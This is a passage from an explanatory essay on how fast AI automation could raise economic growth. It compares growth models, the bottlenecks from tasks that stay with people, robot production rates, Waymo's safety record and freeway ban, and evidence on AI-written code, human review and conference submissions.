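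This result provides little evidence about whether a research loop could take off, because the model restricts the loop in two ways. First, AI cannot speed up research by more than it speeds up the economy as a whole. Second, new ideas make people more productive but do not help AI take over more tasks, because Korinek and colleagues set AI's progress in advance for each scenario. They describe the estimated research effect as likely a lower bound.

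### Research on AI itself

Research on AI software is the best candidate for an early loop, because people do almost all of it at a computer. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organization Forethought finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, AI that could do all of this research might produce dramatically better AI within months, even without new chips.

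To see why that comparison matters, suppose the number of automated researchers a data center can run is proportional to the efficiency of their software.

1. In the first case, a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually makes software 1.5 percent more efficient. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 21 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the whole infinite series takes less than five years.
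2. In the second case, the effect is a third of a percent, as for technology in general. Each doubling then takes four times as long as the last, and progress soon slows to a crawl.

But Forethought's comparison comes from years when laboratories were adding computing power as well as researchers. If much of the progress in software came from experiments on the added chips, the comparison would overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. In the first case, suppose computing power makes up half of research costs and σ within research is 0.5. An unlimited number of automated researchers could then at most double the pace of research. Once research reached that limit, each doubling of efficiency would take about 60 percent longer than the last, and the explosion would not happen.

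In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) go beyond software and model several research sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone.

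Davidson and colleagues ran what they describe as a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. This suggests that a very fast feedback loop in one sector could speed up growth in others, even where people still do most of the work.

If people still had to do the physical work, however, the earlier ceilings on output would apply no matter how good the software became. For the singularity to reach the whole economy, better AI has to keep taking over the other tasks. Davidson and colleagues accept this, and find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI automates tasks fast enough. Davidson gave the same answer in 2021.

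### The assumption that separates the models

Anton Korinek co-wrote both the paper with the six-year singularity and the one with the 0.6 percent gain in ideas. Charles Jones worked on the second paper and on the simulations with Tonetti. So the opposite results come from different assumptions about what machines take over and when, rather than from two schools with different theories of growth.

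| Model | What machines take over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | All labor | Explosive growth |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research, 5 percent of other sectors | Singularity within six years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 4 percent of remaining tasks a year at first, then faster | 13 percent growth after 20 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 1.7 percent of remaining tasks a year at first | 2.6 percent growth in 2075 |
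| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30 percent of labor's work done with AI by 2030, with no help from new ideas | Ideas 0.6 percent higher in 2030 |

Davidson and colleagues start with software research fully automated, whereas Jones and Tonetti do not let AI automate research ahead of the rest of the economy. If AI can do nearly all software research while people still do the work of electricians and nurses, Jones and Tonetti's model will understate how quickly AI improves. The model may still be right about output, because better AI raises output a great deal only if it also automates or speeds up the remaining work.

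The result also depends on the elasticity σ, but not on σ alone. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti get either slow growth or explosive growth, depending on how fast machines improve. *Data-Driven Automation* shows that growth can explode if firms can keep adding capital, even though the last tasks are automated more and more slowly.

The assumption that matters most for the next few decades is therefore the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. At 2 percent a year, people's share of tasks halves in 34 years and growth stays near its historical rate. At 20 percent a year, their share halves in about three years and growth approaches 30 percent, even with a σ of 0.3, if investment keeps up. Automated research makes the higher rate more plausible, but only if AI's discoveries soon lead to machines that can do the physical work and people let them do it.

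## Estimating how long the lagging tasks stay with people

Suppose AI has taken over a third of all work by cost, σ is 0.5, machine work is unlimited and nobody changes jobs. By the fixed-input formula, output is then 1.5 times its old level. If machines then take over half of the remaining work, output doubles. If that doubling takes two years, the economy grows by 41 percent a year. If it takes forty years, growth is 1.7 percent a year, a little slower than usual for the United States.

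Part of the wait for any single task is simple to calculate. If a machine now costs $k$ times as much as a person for the same work, and its relative cost falls at a rate $g$, it becomes the cheaper option after

$$T = \frac{\ln k}{g}$$

years. The first two rates in the table are the speeds at which machines gain on people in Jones and Tonetti's two calibrations, private business and computers.

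| Machine's relative cost falls at | Now costs twice as much | Ten times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 percent a year | 19 years | 64 years | 128 years |
| 9.5 percent a year | 7 years | 24 years | 48 years |
| 35 percent a year (halving every two years) | 2 years | 7 years | 13 years |

Laws, reluctant customers and slow firms can add more years. People who expect a short lag mostly argue that $g$ will be high for the tasks that matter. People who expect a long lag argue that machines are further behind than they appear in demonstrations, and that the delays from laws, customers and firms are long.

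### How scarcity encourages automation

Jones points out that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. In the earlier example of two tasks with equal cost shares and σ at 0.5, pay in the lagging task quadruples as machine work becomes unlimited. A machine that used to cost ten times as much as the worker then costs 2.5 times as much. If machines improve at the computer industry's pace, the time until the machine costs no more than the worker falls from 24 years to 10.

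High pay for a lagging task also gives inventors a reason to automate it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at the same rate on every task. Coey objects that strong economic incentives would direct innovation at the bottlenecks, raising $g$ there. AI could do much of this work. In the faster of the two futures Jones sketches, billions of virtual research assistants help invent better chips and robots, and the robots take over physical tasks.

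Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, turns the incentive argument into a theorem. In the model, people or computers can do any kind of work ω, and the amount done is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $L$ is human labor, $Q$ is the computing power that firms devote to the work, and α is how much computing it takes to replace one unit of labor. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if its quantity or its value at the margin has to rise without limit when total output does. Likely examples are growing food, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays within bounds, as might be true of crafts, hospitality or literature. The theorem is that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some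 supplementary work to themselves.

To see why, suppose that in the two-task example computers do the first task, people do the second, and a unit of the second would take 100 times as much computing as a unit of the first.

1. At the start, a unit of either task is worth the same. Using computers for the second task would waste them, so firms leave it to people.
2. Computing power grows tenfold, and all of it goes into the first task. With σ at 0.5, an extra unit of the second task is now worth 100 times as much as an extra unit of the first.
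3. From then on it pays to use some of the new computing power for the second task. Both tasks can now grow, and in the long run output grows as fast as computing power.

If computing power doubles every year, the bottleneck lasts a little over three years, or ten years if the second task needs a million times as much computing as the first. With σ at 0.3, these periods shrink to two and six years, because the lagging work becomes valuable sooner. So a low σ lowers the ceiling on output but also strengthens the incentive to remove it.

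Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is broader than the one used so far. In a CES production function with any finite σ, the value of an extra unit of a task whose quantity is fixed rises without limit as output grows, so every task is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. Work can stay supplementary permanently only in some other kind of economy, where people value the work but the value of an extra unit stays bounded.

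The theorem assumes that a finite amount of computing can replace people at all valuable work, and that computing power grows without limit. For physical work, Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery the job needs, and counts energy along with computing power. For work that seems to need a human touch, Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for its absence. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a person. The world's computers can now perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second, and Restrepo cites an estimate that this could eventually reach $10^{54}$.

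The first premise assumes away much of the case for a long lag. The theorem gives no dates, but it shows that bottlenecks can end in two ways. If computing power is scarce, firms automate an occupation's least demanding tasks first, and pay changes smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate a task, firms automate it as soon as someone finds out how, and pay can jump.

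### The dispute over Jones and Tonetti's pace

Dates require an automation rate. If the starting rates in Jones and Tonetti's simulations stayed constant, the average remaining task would wait 59 years in the private business case and 25 in the computer case. (Both rates rise over time, so the actual waits in the simulations are shorter.)

Coey was responding to the January draft, which did not include the computer case. Besides undirected innovation, Coey listed several other things missing from the model:

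- AI research that improves AI itself, as distinct from ideas in general;
- the possibility that AI makes scientists better at combining earlier work and choosing what to test;
- the news of the last three to five years, which a model fitted to decades of data treats as more of the same;
- digital workers that investors can add in large numbers;
- tasks that people and machines do together, so that better machines make the person more productive.

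The computer case, which appeared in the version of March 29, assumes that AI breaks with the past, which mostly answers the complaint about old data. Even then, Jones and Tonetti find that automating away the weak links takes about 40 years. A rough one-equation approximation in their appendix gives 23 years.

Adding digital workers to the model would change less than Coey suggests. Machines already substitute perfectly for people within each task, and investment already builds more of them. Digital workers would matter only if they were good at tasks that other machines do badly, or if investors could add them much faster than other equipment. The omission of directed innovation is more serious, and the computer case does not address it. In that case, machines still improve at the same rate on easy and hard tasks, and they still start far behind on the hard ones.

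Bayesian Investor had seen the computer case and still found it too slow. Jones and Tonetti infer a long tail of stubborn tasks from historical data that, according to Bayesian Investor, ends between 2017 and 2023, depending on the source. Bayesian Investor argues that AI passed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to another, and that this has not yet had much effect on the data. He expects machines to beat people by about 2030 at those of Jones's supposedly stubborn tasks that growth requires, and concludes that σ would then stop mattering because human labor would no longer be a weak link. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because if energy became the bottleneck, output would still depend on how well other inputs could substitute for energy.

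ChatGPT's labels left people with 19 percent of tasks in 2023. For Bayesian Investor's forecast to hold, machines would have to cut that to 1 percent between 2026 and 2040. They would need to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, five times the computer case's starting rate. No sector that Jones and Tonetti studied provides a precedent for this. A robot able to learn most physical jobs could still do it, because it would automate many tasks at once. The post attributes roughly all of the disagreement to when such robots will arrive. It expects them around 2030, while Jones's slow case would put them in the 2040s or later.

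### How soon robots could do the work

Even by this optimistic account, robots in 2026 cannot yet do general labor as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor describes the robots' software as incomplete and says training a robot for a particular task may still be expensive, but argues that improving the software now depends mainly on more computing power and data. Bayesian Investor also considers the remaining hardware problems fairly ordinary engineering.

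The post cites two papers, *ALOHA Unleashed* and one on a robot-control model called π0, as evidence that software can overcome the limits of a robot's hands. In the first, a two-armed robot tied shoelaces, which The Gradient had listed as an unsolved problem in 2023. That is real progress, but a laboratory demonstration doesn't show that the same robot could spend a month rewiring strangers' houses. Bayesian Investor also takes a well-known chart by the research group METR, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks, and extends it to physical work. This argument is weaker because the chart mostly covers software work, where a failed attempt does little harm and a program can try again at once.

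Once capable robots exist, companies have to build enough of them. The United States has about 63 million workers outside the cognitive occupations. The next table shows how long it would take to build 63 million robots if each does one person's work and none wear out. The starting volumes and growth rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Robots built in the first year | Output grows 30% a year | Output doubles every year | Output triples every year |
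|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 years | 13 years | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 20 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11 years | 6 years | 4 years |

These times would be shorter if robots worked nights and weekends, and longer if they broke down often. In most of the table, growth in output matters more than the starting volume. If production starts at 100,000 robots, going from 30 percent growth to annual doubling shortens the time by 11 years. Starting with ten times as many robots shortens it by 9 years at 30 percent growth, but by only 3 if output doubles every year.

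Doubling robot output every year would be hard to sustain. Large American manufacturing projects take about 26 months to complete, as Kording and Marinescu noted. With that delay, robot makers would always need three and a half times as much factory capacity under construction as they had running. Robots could help build the factories and other robots, but robot makers would still need motors, chips and metals from suppliers, who would have to expand just as fast.

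A two-year lag looks implausible for physical work as a whole, even if a good general-purpose robot went on sale tomorrow. A ten-year lag is possible if production starts at tens or hundreds of thousands of robots a year and doubles annually. Individual tasks could be automated much sooner, since firms would send the first robots where labor was most expensive.

### People working to an AI's instructions

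AI might also relieve a shortage of skilled workers before robots arrive. A system that watched through a headset camera could tell an inexperienced person which wire to disconnect, check the result and explain the next step. The person would do the physical work while relying on AI for much of the skill. Coey's point about joint production applies here, since better AI would directly increase how much lagging work people get done.

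An earlier example, with two thirds of costs lagging and σ at 0.5, gives a rough idea of the gain from step-by-step guidance. Output rose 1.64-fold when 19 percent of displaced inputs moved successfully, and would rise 1.88-fold if guidance raised that share to 50 percent. The gain could come within months, because the workers already exist and many of them own a phone with a camera.

The Gradient gives a good reason to doubt that AI guidance can replace hands-on experience. It quotes the writer Dan Wang on process knowledge, which is hard to write down as instructions. Someone without cooking experience will probably make a disappointing dish even with a well-equipped kitchen and an extremely detailed recipe. AI that can watch the pan and answer questions is better than a recipe, but it cannot give a beginner manual skill. Licensing rules could also keep AI-guided beginners out of the trades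 where they would help most.

Guidance has mixed effects on how long the bottleneck lasts. It eases the shortage, so pay rises less and the reward for full automation is smaller. But recordings of thousands of people carrying out instructions could help train the robots that later replace them.

### Why a capable machine may still wait

Physical work requires a level of reliability that demonstrations rarely test. A robot that performs 1,000 actions a day, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, fails about once a day. A failed attempt at plumbing can flood a kitchen, while a failed attempt at writing software usually wastes a little computing time. Firms would therefore keep people nearby, and those people would limit total output, just as people who check AI's work do.

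Proving reliability also takes time. If human workers cause a certain kind of accident once in 25 million hours of work, a robot maker would need about 75 million hours without such an accident to be 95 percent confident that its robots were safer. It could collect those hours quickly with a million robots in service, but it might not get permission to deploy that many without the evidence.

A lot of useful knowledge has never been written down. In the Gradient essay, a journalist and an AI researcher wrote that they were constantly surprised by how many questions had no good answer on the internet or in books because the experts who knew the answer had never bothered to record it. They concluded that AI may have to learn some jobs by doing them, which is hard to allow when the job is running a multinational firm or teaching a child to swim. The argument is weaker than it was in 2023, because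 people have since given AI systems far more practical work, but it still applies where mistakes are dangerous.

Law and politics can keep a task with people long after a machine can do it. The Gradient's best example is the London Underground, whose drivers earned close to twice the national median although technology that could partly or wholly replace them had existed for decades. This is a problem for the argument that high pay attracts automation, because high pay also gives workers a reason to resist it, and a small group that can stop a city's trains is well placed to do so. According to the essay, regulation and complex physical processes hold back growth in housing, energy, transportation and health care, which together make up over a third of US GDP.

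The Baumol effect should weaken this resistance over time. A rule that protects work making up 1 percent of the economy's costs attracts little attention, but if that work grew to 20 percent of costs, everyone else would have a strong reason to change the rule. Places that changed it first would also become richer than their neighbors. The change could still be slow, as it has been in housing policy.

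Some customers will still want a person to serve them. The Gradient argues that teaching may be mostly about motivating students, and that medicine combines treatment with emotional support. Restrepo replies that few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. That is persuasive for diagnosis, but less so for kindergartens or concerts. Restrepo, too, thinks live performance and hospitality may stay with people.

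Organizations are another source of delay. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

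Two of the three had argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of their examples is a tool that failed when hospitals used it to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Such failures make hospitals cautious about the next tool, even when it is much better.

Kapoor and colleagues treat these delays as changeable. They criticize people who only observe that clinical trials are slow, and they ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, the length of a lag is partly a choice, so past delays are an uncertain guide. Governments that saw a large gain within reach might reform institutions they have so far left alone.

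### Driverless cars as a test case

Driving combines nearly all of these obstacles. Jones uses it as his example of a slow transformation because more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 driverless-car race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Gradient cites a review of 31 predictions about self-driving that industry insiders had made since 1960. All 27 that had come due by 2023 were wrong.

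The same essay quoted two forecasters who said that developers had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers. That judgment is now out of date, since Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

Waymo's safety record is good. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In its own analysis of about 270 million miles, Waymo counted 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies roughly 185 such crashes instead of 1,026.

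Despite this record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but these did not stop the problem, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The regulator called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. A separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared clip of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break.

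Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued.

Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers, as a case of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. The November order doesn't quite fit that description. Cars with a low average crash rate can still endanger a road crew if they keep making the same mistake nearby, and the regulator acted only after the first correction had failed. When a human driver enters a work zone, the authorities can suspend one license, but Waymo's cars share a design and software, so a flaw in a few of them casts doubt on the whole fleet. Shared software also helps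 with repairs, since an effective correction can reach every car at about the same time.

If a human driver gives two rides an hour and works 40 hours a week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides are the work of about 6,000 drivers. To do the work of a million drivers, Waymo would have to double its service a little more than seven times. More than two decades after the DARPA race, cars can do most of the task, often better than people, but they have barely changed the number of people who do it.

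The 20-year lag for driving is not a good estimate for every physical task. Some tasks could take less time, because developers of self-driving cars worked without today's general-purpose AI for much of that period, and a car at speed is more dangerous than most robots would be in a warehouse. But driving is easier than many lagging tasks in that a car never has to pick anything up. It seems reasonable to expect a lag of one to three decades between a convincing demonstration and widespread use for work around the public, and much shorter lags in warehouses and factories, where a company controls the site.

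### Signs of a loosening bottleneck

Pay in the lagging occupations can be tracked readily but is easy to misread. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Such rising pay suggests that people still do the weak-link tasks. In Restrepo's model, however, if the obstacle is know-how, an occupation's pay drops abruptly when machines learn the last of its tasks.

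Pay in a trade can also fall because displaced office workers crowd into it. Employment helps distinguish this from automation, because newcomers increase the number of people doing the work, whereas machines reduce that number while the amount of work done rises.

Other signs should appear earlier, though each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Robots work for months in ordinary homes and on building sites | The maker chose unusually easy sites |
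| One person supervises 50 robots instead of five | Remote staff quietly handle the difficult moments |
| A robot learns a new job from a few hours of examples | The new job closely resembles an old one |
| Insurers charge less to cover a robot than a person | The robot does only the safer part of the job |
| Regulators lift a restriction and do not have to restore it | The company avoids the conditions that caused trouble |
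| Robot makers begin factories with several times today's capacity | Investors are too optimistic |

For driverless cars, the next useful sign will be whether Waymo returns to California's freeways and then drives through construction zones without another order. For robots in general, new factories would give about two years' warning of a surge in supply. Pay and employment would change last, after the machines had spread, so they can confirm that a bottleneck has eased but are little help in predicting it.

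## Checking the estimate against the record

If lagging tasks limit total output, making one input very cheap should raise output only a little, and that input's share of spending should fall. Several past cases of automation let us check both predictions.

### Computing, farming and cloth

The history of computing fits the estimate. While the price of computing collapsed, US growth stayed near 2 percent a year, and computing's share of business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. The falling share is better evidence than the steady growth, which is hard to interpret. With computing at 4 percent of costs and σ at 0.5, unlimited computing would have raised output by only 4 percent, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year over 25 years. If σ were 1 and computing had become a hundred times cheaper, output would have risen by 20 percent, or about 0.7 points a year. Economists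 could overlook even that gain, because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without computers.

Electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI could be the next invention that keeps it at 2 percent for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible.

In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, total factor productivity in American farming grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2021, about a tenfold rise. In private business as a whole, it grew by 1.2 percent a year, or 2.4-fold by 2023. But people can eat only so much, and farming shrank to 1 or 2 percent of the economy, as Barnett pointed out in Epoch AI's study of remote work. If farming is 1.5 percent of the economy, another year of 3.3 percent growth in its productivity adds only 0.05 percentage points to national productivity growth. The larger benefit came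 from workers leaving farms to produce other things, which took generations.

Barnett's opposite case was British textiles, whose share of the economy grew after machines made cloth cheap. If the price of cloth halves and customers buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and the industry's rapid progress adds more to overall growth. However, the British mills' growth did not depend only on British demand, because they could also sell abroad, which the world economy as a whole cannot do.

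### What freezing automation would have cost

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. They split TFP growth into two parts:

$$g_{TFP} = b + s\,d$$

Here $b$ combines people's improvement at their tasks with all other sources of TFP growth, $s$ is capital's share of income, and $d$ is how much faster machines improve than people. The calculation for private business from 1950 to 2023 follows.

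1. Output per unit of labor, adjusted for changes in labor's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. Some of that growth came from concentrating people on fewer tasks. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and with σ at 0.3 this accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points.
3. That leaves $b$ at about −0.1 percent a year, so people and everything else together contributed almost nothing.
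4. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital earned 35 percent of income on average, so $d$ has to be about 3.6 percentage points.

Strictly, these values are limits. They assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

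Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. Work on the already automated tasks would have become so plentiful that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. The machines' faster improvement would then have added little to growth. They calculate that, without further automation, TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

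The 1.7 percent in step 2 comes from task labels that ChatGPT's Deep Research tool produced. Jones and Tonetti had considered hiring research assistants to search the literature instead. They asked the tool only for tasks that were essential throughout the period and that people could in principle do, and had it divide partly automated tasks into smaller ones. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are.

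The table shows how the results for private business change with σ and with the automation rate.

| Assumption | $b$, percent a year | $d$, points a year | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1 | 0.1 | not reported |

The σ = 0.5 row is hard to believe. A loss of more than 100 percent means TFP would have fallen if automation had stopped, and a $b$ of −0.9 means people and everything else got worse by nearly 1 percent a year for 73 years. Either σ between tasks is below 0.5, or ChatGPT counted too many tasks as automated. The last row shows how much the results depend on ChatGPT's labels. If automation was only half as fast, machines hardly improved faster than people, and almost all TFP growth came from something else.

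The estimate of automation's share of past growth has also changed. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), summarizing a February talk, put it at "around half". Jones and Tonetti point out that the share depends on how automation's contribution is defined. Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing by itself, so the 87 percent consists of the gains machines made afterward.

The calculation assumes a σ below 1 from the start, so it does not test whether bottlenecks exist. It shows that if tasks are complements, most past growth came from giving machines more tasks, and relatively little came from making them better at the tasks they already had.

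### One improvement at a time

Cheap computing, combine harvesters and power looms each transformed one part of the economy while most of the rest changed slowly. Such cases can show that σ is below 1, but they are a poor guide to the effect of improving many inputs together, because automating a set of tasks together produces a larger gain than compounding the gains from automating each one alone.

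The period since 1950 comes closer to a broad test. By ChatGPT's labels, people's share of tasks in private business fell from 67 to 19 percent over 73 years, and growth stayed moderate. But if machines had taken over the same tasks in seven years, they would have taken over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks each year. With the same σ of 0.3, the relation between automation and growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would then give growth of roughly 25 percent a year, if investment had kept up.

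So a century of steady growth is evidence about the pace of automation at least as much as about σ. Someone who expects AI to automate tasks ten times as fast as in the past can accept all of Jones and Tonetti's accounting and still expect a boom. But the record also gives a reason to doubt the faster pace, since Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Some of that time went to building power lines and reorganizing factories, and the physical part of AI's spread will face similar delays.

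### More code, slightly more software

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks today, because AI has changed programming more than most work and developers leave detailed records of each step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. (Demirer also co-wrote the paper on chaining tasks.)

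The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that developers in the comparison group were also using AI undetected. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison for coding tools without AI. The AI tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

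| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A 180 percent rise in commits therefore led to only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing a pull request. They estimate a σ of 0.25 between that output and human effort, close to the value Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

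In a simplified version with a single stage, a release combines commits with human work on reviewing and launching, with σ at 0.25. For 2.8 times as many commits to produce 1.3 times as many releases, the human work must make up about 43 percent of the original cost. Releases could then never rise by more than 33 percent, however much code AI wrote, so the observed 30 percent rise would already be most of the possible gain. With the same cost shares and a σ of 1, releases would have risen by 80 percent. The full model has a looser limit because it has several stages and lets AI help with the later ones.

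Counting releases may exaggerate the bottleneck, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single feature. If developers put more into each version, the output that reached users grew by more than 30 percent. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and some may have adopted it because they were about to start a large project. Matching on past activity removes only part of that problem.

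Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. From mid-2025 the number of new apps rose sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, rose more mildly on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of the apps had hardly any users.

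So far, the app data look more like the case of food than that of cloth. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use. For example, a firm that builds a better scheduling system for its trucks benefits from it, but the system never appears in app store downloads.

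### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to human review when the volume of work surges. It analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed, with AI's help, within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the gains are probably larger than at a typical firm.

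Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate AI's effect from everything else that changed, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a smaller gain of 46 percent. A simpler estimate, which averages over developers' early and later months with AI, is 42 percent. Two stricter methods lower that average to 14 and 18 percent. Neither result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came with practice as output kept climbing for months.

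Reviewers did not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. The company closed the gap mostly by using less human review for each change:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

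Multiplying these shares by the volume shows that the number of pull requests with written human comments grew only about 1.7-fold, hardly more than the number of reviewers did. If the company had required such comments on the same share of changes as before, its reviewers could have handled about 1.7 times the old volume instead of 3.1 times.

This supports both sides of the argument about bottlenecks. Careful human review was scarce, as the bottleneck account predicts, but the company found a way to need less of it. Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and soon after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature.

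These measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Counting reversals misses unnoticed security flaws and code that will be hard to change in three years. If the quality holds up, much of the old review was unnecessary, and estimates based on the hours people used to spend on it overstate the bottleneck. If it does not, the company has only postponed some of the human work.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most large companies depend heavily on old software, so they may see smaller gains. The study also does not show that customers received twice as much, because a pull request is only a step toward a finished product.

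### A conference with twice as many proofs

In theoretical computer science, expert attention is the scarce resource. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's main conferences, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026, and it lists 1,665 for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter.

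The program committee has 99 members, so 1,665 papers come to about 17 per member, compared with 8 if there had been 800. The total is slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that STOC had called reasonable to expect, even though the conference limited each author to five papers. Submissions also surged at other conferences, rising by 50 percent in a year at SODA, another theory conference, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

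STOC also requires a video in which an author explains the work. Its *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes per video, which comes to nearly 700 hours across the whole conference. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merit. The rule makes authors spend time showing that they understand their work, which saves reviewers some of the time needed to check this.

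*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) reports that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly meets the standard of the major conferences, and proposes a new way of sorting submissions. Reviewers may use AI to check proofs, so correctness need not remain the main obstacle. Deciding which results matter and explaining them to other researchers is harder to hand over to AI, because conferences exist partly so that people can learn from one another. This bottleneck limits human understanding more than it limits the results. Mathematical knowledge can still grow faster than a conference can discuss it, since anyone can use a correct algorithm whether or not STOC accepts the paper.

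### What the national figures show

US businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent during that quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), while manufacturing productivity rose at only 0.3 percent.

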